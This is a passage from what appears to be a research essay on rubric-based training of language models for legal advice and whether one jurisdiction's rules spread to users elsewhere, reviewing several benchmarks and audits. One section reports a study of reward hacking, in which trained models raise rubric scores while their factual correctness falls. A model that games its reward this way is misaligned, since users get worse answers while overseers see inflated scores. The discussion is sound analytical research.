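| Human expert, compared with the other expert | 0.813 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.535 |

The two OpenAI models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and the team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. These figures support using a model as the judge, but they do not measure whether the criteria are good law. A judge model and an expert can agree perfectly that an answer contains a rule that is wrong for the user. The figures also do not show whether agreement is lower for some jurisdictions than for others.

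Judge models also sometimes credit answers that meet only part of a criterion, which could matter for jurisdiction. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) examines 53,447 cases in which a judge model credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 32.9% of them, the criterion required several things and the answer contained only some. In another 16.6%, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification.

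The criterion "States that under German law the notice period is two months" has two parts, the law and the period. If a judge model gives credit for "two months" alone, training would not reward the model being trained for naming German law. The cases of this mistake came from medicine and science, so how often it happens with legal criteria is unknown. Scoring the two parts as separate criteria would make the mistake less likely, but an answer could then earn credit for the period without naming the law.

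### What rubric training teaches beyond the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether answers with higher rubric scores are actually better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, once with a weak judge model (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the results with three leading models from different companies that were not used in training.

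With the weak judge model, the rewards rose while the answers improved much less. Early in the medical training, the three checkers rejected 39% of the newly earned credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the strong judge model, they rejected between 15% and 21% throughout.

A more worrying result is that the checkers' preference reversed when they graded without the rubrics. In the medical training with the strong judge model, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when grading without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

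A likely cause is that the rubrics mostly listed things to include. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for things to include, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of those for errors or unwanted content. Its answers also grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and that changing the weights and retraining would be a better test.

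This has two opposing effects on the notice question. "Does not assume a country" requires leaving something out, and rubrics tend to neglect such requirements. But the flat American answer led in the example because of penalties for foreign law. Without any penalties, it would earn 7 on average and the three-country answer would earn 10. Rubrics like the medical ones might therefore train a model to list many countries' rules instead of assuming one. Some of those rules could be invented, and a German lawyer's rubric would have no criterion for catching a false statement about Brazil.

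Cai and colleagues trained a legal model with a reward that covered legal content and reasoning as well as style. They compared it with a common alternative that checks only the final result, such as the charge or the sum of money. After fine-tuning, the model averaged 60.62 on five Chinese legal tasks. Rewarding only the result left the average almost unchanged at 60.86, while their own reward raised it to 66.66. On a separate reasoning test, rewarding only the result lowered the score for identifying the legal basis from 39.40 to 37.90. A model can thus get better at what its reward measures while an unmeasured part of the answer stays the same or gets worse, and most rubrics probably don't measure the choice of jurisdiction.

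Their method also makes assumptions about jurisdiction harder to find. The judge model scores legal content by rating the parties, facts, statutes and decision without a reference answer, so its ratings depend on which statutes it treats as applicable. A second model learns to predict which answers get better ratings and supplies the reward. A lawyer in Berlin could object to a line in a written rubric, but she can't find the same assumption by reading a reward model's parameters. All the training data were Chinese, so the assumption that Chinese law applies was always correct, and nothing in the training would have shown the model when to drop it.

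### Criteria that decide whether others apply

One way to limit a local rule is to make its points depend on another criterion. GEAR, a scoring method from Lv, Chen and colleagues' *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), does this. Before training, a language model reads each question and its rubric and marks which criteria depend on others. If an answer fails a criterion, any criterion that depends on it keeps 60% of its value if the dependency is weak, 20% if it is strong, and nothing if the failed criterion determines whether the dependent one applies at all.

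Suppose the German rubric has one criterion for recognizing that German law governs the job and another, worth 10 points, for the two-month period. An answer that gives only "two months" would earn 10 points in a plain sum. Under GEAR it would earn 6, 2 or 0, depending on how the first model had marked the link between the two criteria. This scoring would reward the model in training for establishing the governing law before stating the rule.

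Lv and colleagues tested GEAR on PLawBench, the set of Chinese legal tasks, and on medical and writing tasks. They trained on 200 of the legal questions and tested on 50 others. Compared with a plain sum, GEAR raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 68.4 to 75.2 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 69.5 to 76.9. A strict version, which removed all the points whenever any dependency failed, did worse than the plain sum, probably because one mistake by the judge model could remove credit that an answer deserved.

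Writing each condition into the text of the criterion that depended on it, and returning to a plain sum, recovered part of the gain. Across all three kinds of task, this raised Qwen's average from 66.4 to 69.9, compared with 72.6 for GEAR. Adding "if German law applies" to a criterion is therefore probably worth doing even if the scoring formula stays the same.

These results are encouraging for jurisdiction but only indirectly relevant to it. The instructions for PLawBench told the first model to "rarely" use criteria that switch others on, and to treat conclusions, facts, reasoning and statutes as core requirements. Most of the links it found in the legal rubrics were therefore probably of the kind "reasoning depends on facts", and all the tasks came from one country. GEAR also can't represent criteria that exclude each other, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge. Only one of "no notice", "five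 weeks" and "two months" can be right for any one employee, so a rubric that covered all three countries would need more than GEAR.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model on one country's rubrics and then tested it on another country's law. The closest is *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026). It starts with 100 questions based on a manual of criminal law for the Australian state of Victoria. Four models answered each question using ten retrieved passages, which did not always include the one with the answer. The researchers then trained reward models to prefer answers that the passages supported, or "the context is insufficient" when the key passage was missing.

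Reward models trained mainly on these Victorian examples also became better at judging answers about American law. On a test about housing statutes, their accuracy at picking the better of two answers rose by 16.2 percentage points. This is encouraging for the skill of sticking to a source, which is much the same in both countries. But the passages supplied the law, so the models did not have to decide which country's rules applied. Franzone and colleagues did not test answers drawn from a model's memory, which the employee may get when she asks a chatbot about her notice period.

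*From Query to Counsel* (2026) has a similar limit. Its system was trained only on Chinese legal consultations but did well on English-language and Korean legal questions, which shows that a way of breaking down a legal problem can carry over to another country. The results don't establish whether the system sometimes applied Chinese rules to those questions, because an average score can rise even if a few answers use the wrong law.

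A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would train several copies of one small model on the same legal questions, with the same weights and number of steps. One copy would get rubrics based on Californian law, another German rubrics, and others mixtures. A control copy would get rubrics that hold in any country, such as those for arithmetic or clear writing. Half the training questions would name the jurisdiction in one version of the experiment, and none would in another.

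Each copy would then answer new questions in three versions, one naming California, one naming Germany and one naming no place. If the control copy applied the Californian rule to 5% of the questions that named Germany, and the copy trained on Californian rubrics did so for 15%, the rubrics would have raised the rate of this error by ten percentage points. Repeating the experiment with German rubrics and checking for German rules in answers about California would show how much of the effect came from the rubrics and how much from the model's earlier training, which may well favour American law. Questions about a country that none of the rubrics covered would show whether the rubrics also changed answers about other places.

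Training on the mixtures would test the reasoning behind the notice example. Under that example's weights, when the prompt names no country, answers that give Californian law without qualification should score higher than clarifying questions once Californian rubrics make up more than about 44% of the total. They should also score higher than answers that cover every country once that share passes about two thirds. If the model switched to Californian answers at a much lower or higher share, or never switched, the simple averages would be a poor guide to real training.

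The new questions should also cover areas of law absent from the training. A model trained on Californian employment rubrics might give Californian answers about dismissal simply because it had learned those rules. If it also gave Californian answers about divorce, it would have learned something broader and more troubling, which is to assume that Californian law applies.

CROSSLEX could supply much of the material. It has 385 sets of facts across contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, with about a fifth reserved for testing. The facts avoid terms that would reveal a jurisdiction, and legal professionals checked the answers. Yang and colleagues have promised to release the data once their paper is accepted. The CROSSLEX questions are multiple-choice, so lawyers from each place would still have to write rubrics for open answers. Someone would also have to remove the jurisdiction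 from the questions for the third form of the test.

The remedy would depend on which answers changed. If only answers to questions that named no place changed, developers could fix most of the problem by teaching models to ask where the user is or by supplying the location. If answers to questions that named Germany changed too, knowing the location would not be enough, and developers would need more German rubrics or a way to keep the Californian ones from affecting German answers.

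## Which country's rules models assume, and how well they keep rules apart

A model can give an employee the wrong country's rule on notice periods even when it knows the right one. If she doesn't say where she works, the model may assume the wrong country. If she says she works in Berlin, it may still present a Californian rule as German law. Choosing a jurisdiction and applying the rules of a stated one are different abilities. A model could know German employment law perfectly and still assume every English speaker is American, or it could always ask for the country and then get that country's law wrong.

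Researchers have tested which country's rules released models assume and how well the models keep rules apart. These models had already finished training, and their developers rarely disclose which rubrics they used. The results therefore describe the models' behavior without linking it to particular rubric criteria.

### Questions that name no country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 prompts about taxes, employment, benefits, courts and public services, and tried to remove everything that pointed to a country. The prompts are short phrases, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and "Tax filing and payment procedures", and each has an English and a Chinese version.

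The researchers gave the prompts to four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). They also varied the system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the user's text. They either added none, told the model to be helpful, direct and concise, or told it to give only its single best answer. A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written each response, then labelled all 2,520 responses by the country whose rules each response mainly used.

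Combining the figures for the American and Chinese models gives these shares:

| Rules the answer used | English, no system prompt | English, single answer | Chinese, no system prompt | Chinese, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| China | 3.6% | 0.7% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Another country or region | 1.2% | 16.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Several countries | 46.2% | 0.5% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
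| No particular country | 25.5% | 8.3% | 35.5% | 42.9% |

Without a system prompt, nearly three quarters of the English answers compared countries or stayed general. The single-answer instruction eliminated almost all the comparisons and tripled the share using US rules. In Chinese, about half the answers used Chinese rules with or without that instruction. The instruction to be helpful changed the shares using US or Chinese rules by less than six percentage points, but in English it cut comparisons from 46% to 28% of answers and raised general answers from about a quarter to 45%.

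Some of the English answers that used another country's rules probably did so because of the topic. For example, one prompt is about value-added tax, which the United States does not have.

Which country's rules a model used depended more on the language of the prompt than on where its developer was based. Under the single-answer instruction, the Chinese models used US rules for 81.1% of the English prompts, compared with 69.6% for the American models. The American models used China's rules for 58.8% of the Chinese prompts, compared with 46.1% for the Chinese models. Under every system prompt, all seven models used US rules more often in English and China's rules more often in Chinese.

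The models differed in how often they used the rules of their developer's own country. Averaged over the three conditions, Gemini 3 Flash used US rules for 53.9% of the English prompts, Llama for 49.4%, Claude Haiku for 43.3% and GPT-5.4 for 25.0%. None of these four used US rules for more than 2.2% of the Chinese prompts. Among the Chinese models, Qwen3.5-9B used China's rules for 68.3% of the Chinese prompts, DeepSeek for 47.8% and Qwen3-8B for 37.8%, but none used them for more than 6.7% of the English prompts. These figures leave out the rules of other countries, so they do not show how often GPT-5.4, for instance, used China's rules for the Chinese prompts.

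A second bilingual coder relabelled 150 responses and agreed with the original labels on 125 (83.3%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. The labels can support the main finding because the gaps between the languages are far larger than these disagreements could explain.

The same shares may not hold for ordinary questions. The prompts read like titles of encyclopedia articles, which may invite a general or comparative answer, whereas an employee who writes that her employer is letting her go wants a number. Each test also ended after one response, so any question about which country applied went unanswered.

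The wording also contained slight hints of particular countries. Two of the English prompts use the American spelling "labor", and one Chinese prompt uses 行政复议, mainland China's name for a way of challenging official decisions. All the Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, which are standard on the mainland but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Spanish would be a useful further test because it is an official language in about twenty countries.

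### Real users' questions

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, used 3,077 English questions that people had put to chatbots about health, money, law and other sensitive subjects. An answer failed their test for US bias if the question gave no sign of a country and the answer treated American institutions, dollar limits or legal rules as universal. It passed if it clearly labelled them as American or told the user to check local rules. The ranges below cover factual and analytical questions:

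| Model | Failures without web search | Failures with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0–4.9% | 8.0–10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.4–14.2% | 9.1–9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5–10.6% | 20.6–21.0% |

One user asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the model listed American federal agencies and the US government's jobs website. Web search helped only Gemini. The other two models failed more often when they used it, perhaps because their searches returned mostly American pages.

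These rates are much lower than Wang and Suresh's, partly because many of the questions don't depend on any country's law. Only 1,135 of the questions concern money or law, and a model has little opportunity to assume a jurisdiction when answering a question about high-protein foods. The failure rate for legal questions alone could be much higher.

The test for US bias is a rubric criterion, and a developer could use something like it in training, but the reward would be noisy. When two of the researchers applied the test to the same answers, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.28, and it rose to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. Their kappa was above 0.9 on criteria for flattery and dangerous information. The judge model gave the right verdict on 83% of 31 answers.

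Wang and Suresh's coders agreed much better because they had the simpler job of identifying whose rules the answer used. A rubric writer could borrow that approach by having the judge model first identify the country whose rules the answer applied. A separate step would then check whether the question had named that country.

### Matching rules to named jurisdictions

CROSSLEX, by Yang and colleagues, tests whether models can apply the law of a stated jurisdiction. It covers 55 legal issues, such as the minor's contract, with seven sets of facts for each issue. From these 385 sets the team produced 6,149 questions of three types:

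- **Single law:** the question names China, California or Germany, and the model chooses the right conclusion under that law.
- **Combination:** each option gives a conclusion for all three places, and the model chooses the option that is right throughout.
- **Matching:** the model gets a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each place.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 17 models. "All three" counts a matching question as correct only if every assignment is right.

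| Model | Single law | Combination | Matching, all three | Matching, China | Matching, California | Matching, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |
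| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 84.0 | 89.4 | 17.7 | 50.7 | 64.9 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.5 | 94.6 | 15.5 | 60.1 | 47.6 | 43.9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have often learned the possible outcomes but fail to match each one to the right legal system. That would be a serious weakness for a company with staff in Shanghai, Los Angeles and Munich. But the team's selection of questions probably inflated the high scores, and some of the low scores appear to be too low.

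### Why the high scores are probably too high

GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro first answered each question, and the team kept only the questions where all three models agreed on the answer and cited acceptable sources. This was a sensible way to catch badly written questions, but it also removed hard ones on which good models disagree. Legal professionals then reviewed the remaining questions and could correct or reject them, but could not restore any that had been removed.

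A score of 98% to 100% therefore means that leading models do very well on questions that similar models had already agreed on. A user in Munich cannot infer from it how often a model will be right about German law.

The multiple-choice format may also help models answer correctly. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models the four answer options for each question on a Ukrainian judges' exam, but not the questions themselves. After Ovcharov removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer this way, GPT-5.6 still chose the right option on 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 49.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

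Ovcharov attributes this to options that are complete statements of law, which let a model pick the one that sounds like a real rule. The effect was absent from the four-option questions in Fan and colleagues' Swiss exams, where the options only point to numbered statements in the question. CROSSLEX's options are legal conclusions, like the ones Ovcharov describes. Its filter would not have removed guessable questions, since three models can easily agree on an answer they can all guess. Testing models on the options alone would show how much guessing matters.

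Smaller models did worse on German law even in this format. Qwen3-8B answered 94.8% of the single-law questions correctly for China and 89.6% for California, but only 57.1% for Germany. Researchers often use small Qwen models in experiments with rubric rewards, so any confusion about German law in those experiments may be much rarer in leading models.

### Why some low scores may be too low

The matching scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look odd because much smaller models beat both on parts of the task. Qwen3.5-9B correctly matched 60.1% of the Chinese conclusions, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.6, and the 8B DeepSeek model matched 64.9% of the Californian ones, compared with 46.6% for GPT-5.6. The small models are unlikely to know the law better, since both scored lower than the larger ones when the question named a single jurisdiction.

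The low scores are even stranger because the filter also applied to the matching questions, so the team kept only those on which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had agreed on the answer. Unless the professionals later changed many of those answers, the two models' successors are failing more than half of a set that the earlier models had answered correctly.

GPT-5.6's mistakes also cluster. If its errors for the three places were independent, it would match all three correctly in about 11% of questions:

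$$0.476 \times 0.466 \times 0.507 \approx 0.11$$

The actual figure is 43.7%. If the columns cover the same questions, GPT-5.6 must have got all three places wrong on at least 42% of them. A model that confused California with Germany would usually still get China right. Llama 3.3 70B seems more to have ordinary gaps in its knowledge, with 27.6% fully correct compared with the 22% that independent errors would give.

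A format problem would explain all of this. For example, a model might list its answers in a format the scoring program misreads, and so lose all three matches at once. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, and reading the models' raw answers would show whether it is correct.

Claude Opus 4.8's 86.9% is probably the best guide to what a leading model can do on this task. It is well below the 98.7% of questions in which Claude chose the right combination when it could compare ready-made options.

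### Citing the right law

Yang and colleagues also asked models for the legal sources behind each answer. They scored these with F1, which combines the share of a model's citations that are correct with the share of expected sources it cited. If the answer key lists two provisions and a model cites one of them plus an irrelevant one, its F1 is 50%.

On the single-law questions, the four leading commercial models scored between 46.1% and 60.6%, and the open model GLM-5.2 scored highest at 67.9%. On the matching questions, the commercial models ranged from 18.7% for GPT-5.6 to 51.5% for Claude. A combined measure credits citations only when the answer is also right. Claude averaged 52.1% on this measure across the three question types, Gemini 39.0% and GPT-5.6 38.2%. Giving models passages retrieved from the relevant legal texts raised the combined scores only slightly.

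Some of these losses may be unfair, because two provisions can support the same conclusion and the answer key may list only one. But an answer that states the right rule for Munich without the correct citation can give a German lawyer little help in checking it. Criteria that reward the correct citation, such as the five points PLawBench gives for citing Article 308 of China's Civil Code, therefore measure something that a correct conclusion does not guarantee.

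### Other tests across countries

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) gave nine models the same kinds of task on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The models had to identify details such as the type of court, the form of the decision and its subject. Each question concerned a document from one country, so the models never had to tell two countries' rules apart. The same is true of the Swiss exams and Chen and colleagues' Taiwanese exams.

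The results are a poor measure of legal knowledge, because many of the documents contain the answer. A simple program that searched for the name of each label identified the form of Dutch decisions with 96% accuracy. When Ovcharov masked those names, Qwen3 32B's accuracy on the same task fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than always giving the more common answer, while Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy hardly changed.

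Multi-Legal-Bench also shows how much a scoring error can distort a comparison between countries. Its earlier version reported accuracies between 0.3% and 74.8% for the form of Czech decisions. The scoring program checked answers against words without accents, so it marked correctly spelled Czech answers as wrong. After the correction, the range was 69.8% to 93.1%, and Ovcharov withdrew several conclusions. A similar error could have caused GPT-5.6's matching score in CROSSLEX.

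In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) had models write out the law instead of choosing it from a list. They took 100 problems from an online legal advice forum, removed the local details, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each version, cite a provision and summarize it. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the provisions.

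The lawyers found errors in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some were small, such as a citation to the neighbouring subsection, but the rates for serious errors were still 24%, 37% and 46%. Newer models have replaced the three tested, so these rates are out of date, but the kind of mistake is still informative. The laws the models cited most often for each city were local, so the models had generally picked the right legal system and then misdescribed its rules.

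Curran and colleagues suspect that models learn less about places that produce less text. All 32 of the models' citations to New South Wales's tenancy act contained an error, compared with 39% of those to Australia's national employment act. Evidence from the United States suggests that a place's size does not fully explain how well models perform on its law. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) reports that models working from memory scored 0.59 on Mississippi's labour law but 0.316 on Louisiana's, even though Louisiana has more people.

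### What rubric training has to work with

In the notice-period example, training could make the answer that covered three countries more common only if the model sometimes produced it. Wang and Suresh found that, without a system prompt, 46% of the English responses compared countries and 24% used US rules alone. A group of answers to one question could therefore include both kinds, and the rubric would determine which became more common.

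Models easily drop comparisons when the single-answer instruction is in place. A rubric that deducts points for foreign law would also discourage them. A developer can quickly delete an instruction, but would probably have to retrain the model to undo the rubric's effect.

This evidence does not establish that rubrics caused the current defaults. Wang and Suresh suggest that in pretraining text, English phrases such as "income tax" appear mostly near mentions of American institutions, and Chinese legal terms mostly near mentions of mainland ones. The reviewers who rate answers later in training may also be disproportionately American, and a company may add hidden instructions that adapt answers to the user's language. Any of these could produce the pattern in the table, and the audit cannot separate their effects.

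Researchers could partly test, with little work, whether later training makes models more likely to apply US rules. The developers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B have published versions from before the models learned to follow instructions. Researchers could give the early and later versions the same 60 topics, reworded as the opening of an answer so that the early versions could continue the text. If the later versions applied US rules much more often, the later training would be a likely cause. To isolate the effect of rubrics, a developer would have to compare copies of a model saved just before and just after the training stage that used them.

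On CROSSLEX, leading models nearly always recognize the right conclusion for a named jurisdiction, at least on filtered questions, so asking for the user's location or supplying it automatically should prevent many errors. But rubric rewards train models to write answers, which requires recalling a rule, and that is harder than recognizing it in a list. Repeating the three-city test with current models would be more informative, especially if the lawyers also recorded when an answer used another place's law.

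Financial advice has the least evidence. Wang and Suresh's prompts include one on protecting financial consumers and several on tax, and CROSSLEX has no questions on advisers' duties. None of these tests shows whether a model would tell an adviser in London that she may keep fund A's commission because a broker in Dallas could.

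## Whether one country's standards become a global training target

The worry that one country's rubrics could shape legal and financial answers for everyone rests on five premises:

1. Professionals from a few jurisdictions write most of the criteria.
2. Many of those criteria treat a local rule as simply correct.
3. Training carries the rule into answers to questions from other places.
4. The same model serves users in many countries.
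5. Users cannot easily notice that an answer applies the wrong country's rules.

If all five are true, a rule that Californian or Chinese lawmakers passed for their own people helps determine what a model tells a tenant in Lisbon. She had no vote on the rule and may not know that it affected the answer she got.

The argument depends on all five premises, so it is weaker than it may sound. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and thinks they are independent, should be about 33% sure of all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But each premise can be partly true. If training put Californian rules into 3% of the answers people in Lisbon receive, rather than 30%, the harm would be smaller, but the tenant could still lose her deposit.

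### Which few jurisdictions?

Published criteria do not come mainly from one country. Chinese lawyers wrote about two thirds of the legal criteria in the main published sets, and PRBench's questions touch on 114 countries, so a sceptic could fairly doubt that any one country is setting the global standard.

The argument, however, requires only that one country supply a large share of the criteria that train a particular model, especially for questions that name no place, not that it dominate worldwide. In the notice-period example, a share of about 44% was enough for the flat American answer to earn a higher reward than asking where the employee works. If an American developer bought mostly American criteria and a Chinese developer bought mostly Chinese ones, there would be two training targets, and either model could give the tenant in Lisbon the wrong law.

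Nobody outside the companies knows whether their purchases look like this. The premise is plausible, given how data companies recruit, but unproven.

### Criteria that take account of place

Rubric writers can avoid treating a local rule as universal by naming the law in the question and the criterion, or by rewarding a model for asking which law applies. If they did so routinely, the second premise would be false and training would spread much less local law.

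Before Chen and colleagues' experts wrote criteria for LexRubric, a set of Chinese legal questions, they agreed on eight standards for situations that recur in legal advice, such as emergencies and missing facts. The standard on jurisdiction distinguishes questions that state the applicable law, questions that omit it although the answer depends on it, and questions for which it is irrelevant. Under it, a good answer adapts to the jurisdiction and makes no unsupported assumption about it.

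A writer could apply the standard to an employee's questions like this:

| Applicable law | Invented question | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | "I've worked in Munich for five years. How much notice must my employer give me?" | States that the legal minimum is two months, to the end of a month |
| Important but not stated | "I've worked here for five years. How much notice must my employer give me?" | Asks where she works, or gives the rule for each likely country and labels it |
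| Irrelevant | "Can you make my resignation letter sound friendlier?" | Rewrites the letter without a warning that laws differ |

The last row is meant to prevent constant hedging. A model that always replied "this depends on your jurisdiction, so consult a lawyer" would never apply the wrong country's law, but the employee in Munich would learn nothing about her notice period. People would probably also start to skip the warning, even when it mattered.

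Another LexRubric standard distinguishes uncertainty that more information could resolve from uncertainty that would remain anyway. If the employee hasn't said where she works, the model can ask. But if German courts disagree about a clause in her contract, asking more about her circumstances may not help, and the model should explain the disagreement. A rubric that rewarded clarifying questions in both cases would teach the model to ask them even when it should answer.

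LexRubric is a limited test of the jurisdiction standard because it focuses on Chinese law. It could prepare a model to detect that the law is missing, but it did not have to supply the German or Californian answer that should follow.

### The cost of fifty versions

Writing those local answers costs money. Chen and colleagues paid each expert between $44.10 and $73.50 per question for a reference answer and rubric, and three experts worked on each question in turn. The 872 questions cost about $154,000, or $177 each. Suppose a developer has 500 employment tasks and wants a separate version for each of the 50 American states. At the same rate, the cost in dollars would be

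$$500 \times 50 \times 177 = 4{,}425{,}000$$

or about $4.4 million.

The actual cost could be much higher, because Chen and colleagues hired Chinese lawyers and doctoral students. PLawBench's items took about three hours each, and recruiters have offered an American civil-rights attorney $400 an hour. At that rate, each item would cost $1,200 and the total would be $30 million. Someone would also have to update the rubrics when legislatures and courts changed the law, as several did with non-competes in 2025 and 2026.

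It could also be lower, because many criteria would not need rewriting. In the saleswoman's non-compete rubric, the reminder to protect trade secrets applies in all four states, and only the criteria about whether the clause binds her need to change. States with the same rule could share a version.

The largest developers could afford either sum, but a university or a small company probably could not. Even a large developer has little commercial reason to spend the money on places where it has few customers.

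It would take less work to write good local criteria for some jurisdictions and add general criteria that reward the model for finding out where the user is. The model would then have to rely on what it already knows about the remaining jurisdictions.

### What models already know

That plan may work better than the argument's supporters expect. Models learn a good deal of German law from the text they read before any rubric training, and training on American rubrics does not necessarily erase it. On CROSSLEX, leading models nearly always recognised the right conclusion once the question named the jurisdiction. If naming the jurisdiction is enough to get the right law, training has not spread one country's rules very far. This is probably the strongest objection to the argument.

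Writing an answer is harder than recognising one, though, and models differ more when they have to do it. Chen and colleagues tested 18 models on LexRubric. The table shows the percentage of available points that three of them earned for legal accuracy and for clarity:

| Model | Legal accuracy | Clarity and structure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 69.5% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.6% | 92.4% |
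| GPT-5.2 | 37.8% | 86.0% |

GPT-5.2's answers were clear and well organised but earned little more than a third of the points for legal accuracy, on questions that were plainly about China. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because some criteria require citing a particular article of the Chinese code, and an answer that gives the right rule without citing the article loses points. The team also used Qwen models to find weak rubrics, which may have favoured Qwen's own answers, but using GPT-5 as the judge hardly changed the ranking. All three models now have successors, but the results make it risky to assume that every model knows every country's law well enough once it is told which country a question concerns.

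The more serious difficulty is that many users never name their jurisdiction. Wang and Suresh point out that immigrants, international students and people who grew up with a family language often write in the language they find most comfortable, which may not be the language of the country whose rules they need. When the system prompt in their audit required a single answer, 53.3% of the answers to prompts in Chinese used China's rules. A Mandarin-speaking nurse in Toronto who asks about unemployment insurance could get Chinese law, even from an American company's model.

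An app could often solve this by telling the model where the user's phone is. That would help the nurse but mislead a student in Berlin who asks about tax on a flat she rents out in Mumbai. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the missing location or stating which place an answer covers. An app could do both quickly by assuming the phone's location and saying so in the first sentence, so the student could correct it.

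The premise about training is therefore weak for users who say where they are and more plausible for those who don't, though even then it rests on reasoning about rewards rather than a direct experiment.

### Haven't standards always spread?

Law has crossed borders for centuries, often to good effect, so the spread of a professional standard is not bad in itself. Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that borrowing is the main source of legal change. Turkey, for example, took most of its 1926 civil code from Switzerland. More than 140 jurisdictions now require international accounting standards for most of their listed companies. Businesses with no tie to London or New York often choose English or New York law for their contracts because they know the courts and can predict the result.

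Companies spread rules too. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, uses the term "Brussels Effect" for the European Union's power to set standards beyond its borders without anyone else's agreement. A company must follow European rules to sell in the European market, and it will often follow the stricter rule everywhere if that costs less than running two versions of its product. For example, European buyers can generally return online purchases within 14 days, and a shop may offer everyone the same terms to keep its policy simple.

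A language model can spread useful habits in a similar way. A rubric that rewards stating a fund's total cost would help savers in Dallas as well as London. If an adviser in a country with weak rules learned from a model to explain her commission, her clients would benefit from another country's higher standard.

The usual reply is that somebody chose the borrowed rule and could refuse or change it. Turkey's parliament kept married couples' property separate by default, although the Swiss code it borrowed had a different system. The European Union reviews each international accounting standard before making it binding, and in 2004 it left out parts of the standard on financial instruments. New York lets parties with no link to the state choose its law for contracts worth at least $250,000, but that statute excludes contracts for employment and household services. A Californian lawyer who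 writes a rubric has no mandate from the people of Lisbon and probably isn't thinking about them.

Choice alone does not answer Bradford's argument, because a shopper in Texas never voted for the European return policy either. The more important difference is between following a rule and describing it. If the shop extends its 14-day policy to Texas, the shopper can return her sofa, but a chatbot telling her that the law gives her 14 days does not create that right, and the shop can refuse to take the sofa back.

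Pierre Legrand, who disputed the convergence of European legal systems, doubts that even deliberate borrowing works as intended. In *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997), he argued that a rule gets its meaning from the culture of the people who apply it, so only its words can move to another country. Turkey's Swiss-based code gives this argument some support. The code recognised only civil marriage, but many couples still had only a religious ceremony, and parliament repeatedly had to pass laws to legitimise their children. Watson could answer that Turkish courts applied the code for decades.

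The dispute matters more for the documents a chatbot drafts than for its statements of law. Neither scholar would think that a wrong answer changes the law in Lisbon, but contract terms bind the people who sign them. If a model trained on American rubrics routinely added American clauses to Portuguese leases and supply contracts, businesses could come to treat those clauses as normal, and local courts would have to decide what they meant. That would be a real legal transplant, even though no legislature had adopted it. There is no good evidence yet on how often this happens.

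### When users share the same mistake

The usual worry is that countries served by one model would all share its errors. Researchers call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, after planting a single crop that one disease can destroy.

Suppose an employee asks two lawyers about her notice period. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 1% of cases. In another 18% only one is wrong, and their disagreement gives her a reason to check further. Suppose she instead asks two chatbots that are each wrong only 5% of the time but learned the same rule from similar criteria. At worst, both give the same wrong answer in all of those cases, which makes her five times as likely to get two wrong answers as she was with the lawyers, even though each chatbot is more accurate than either lawyer.

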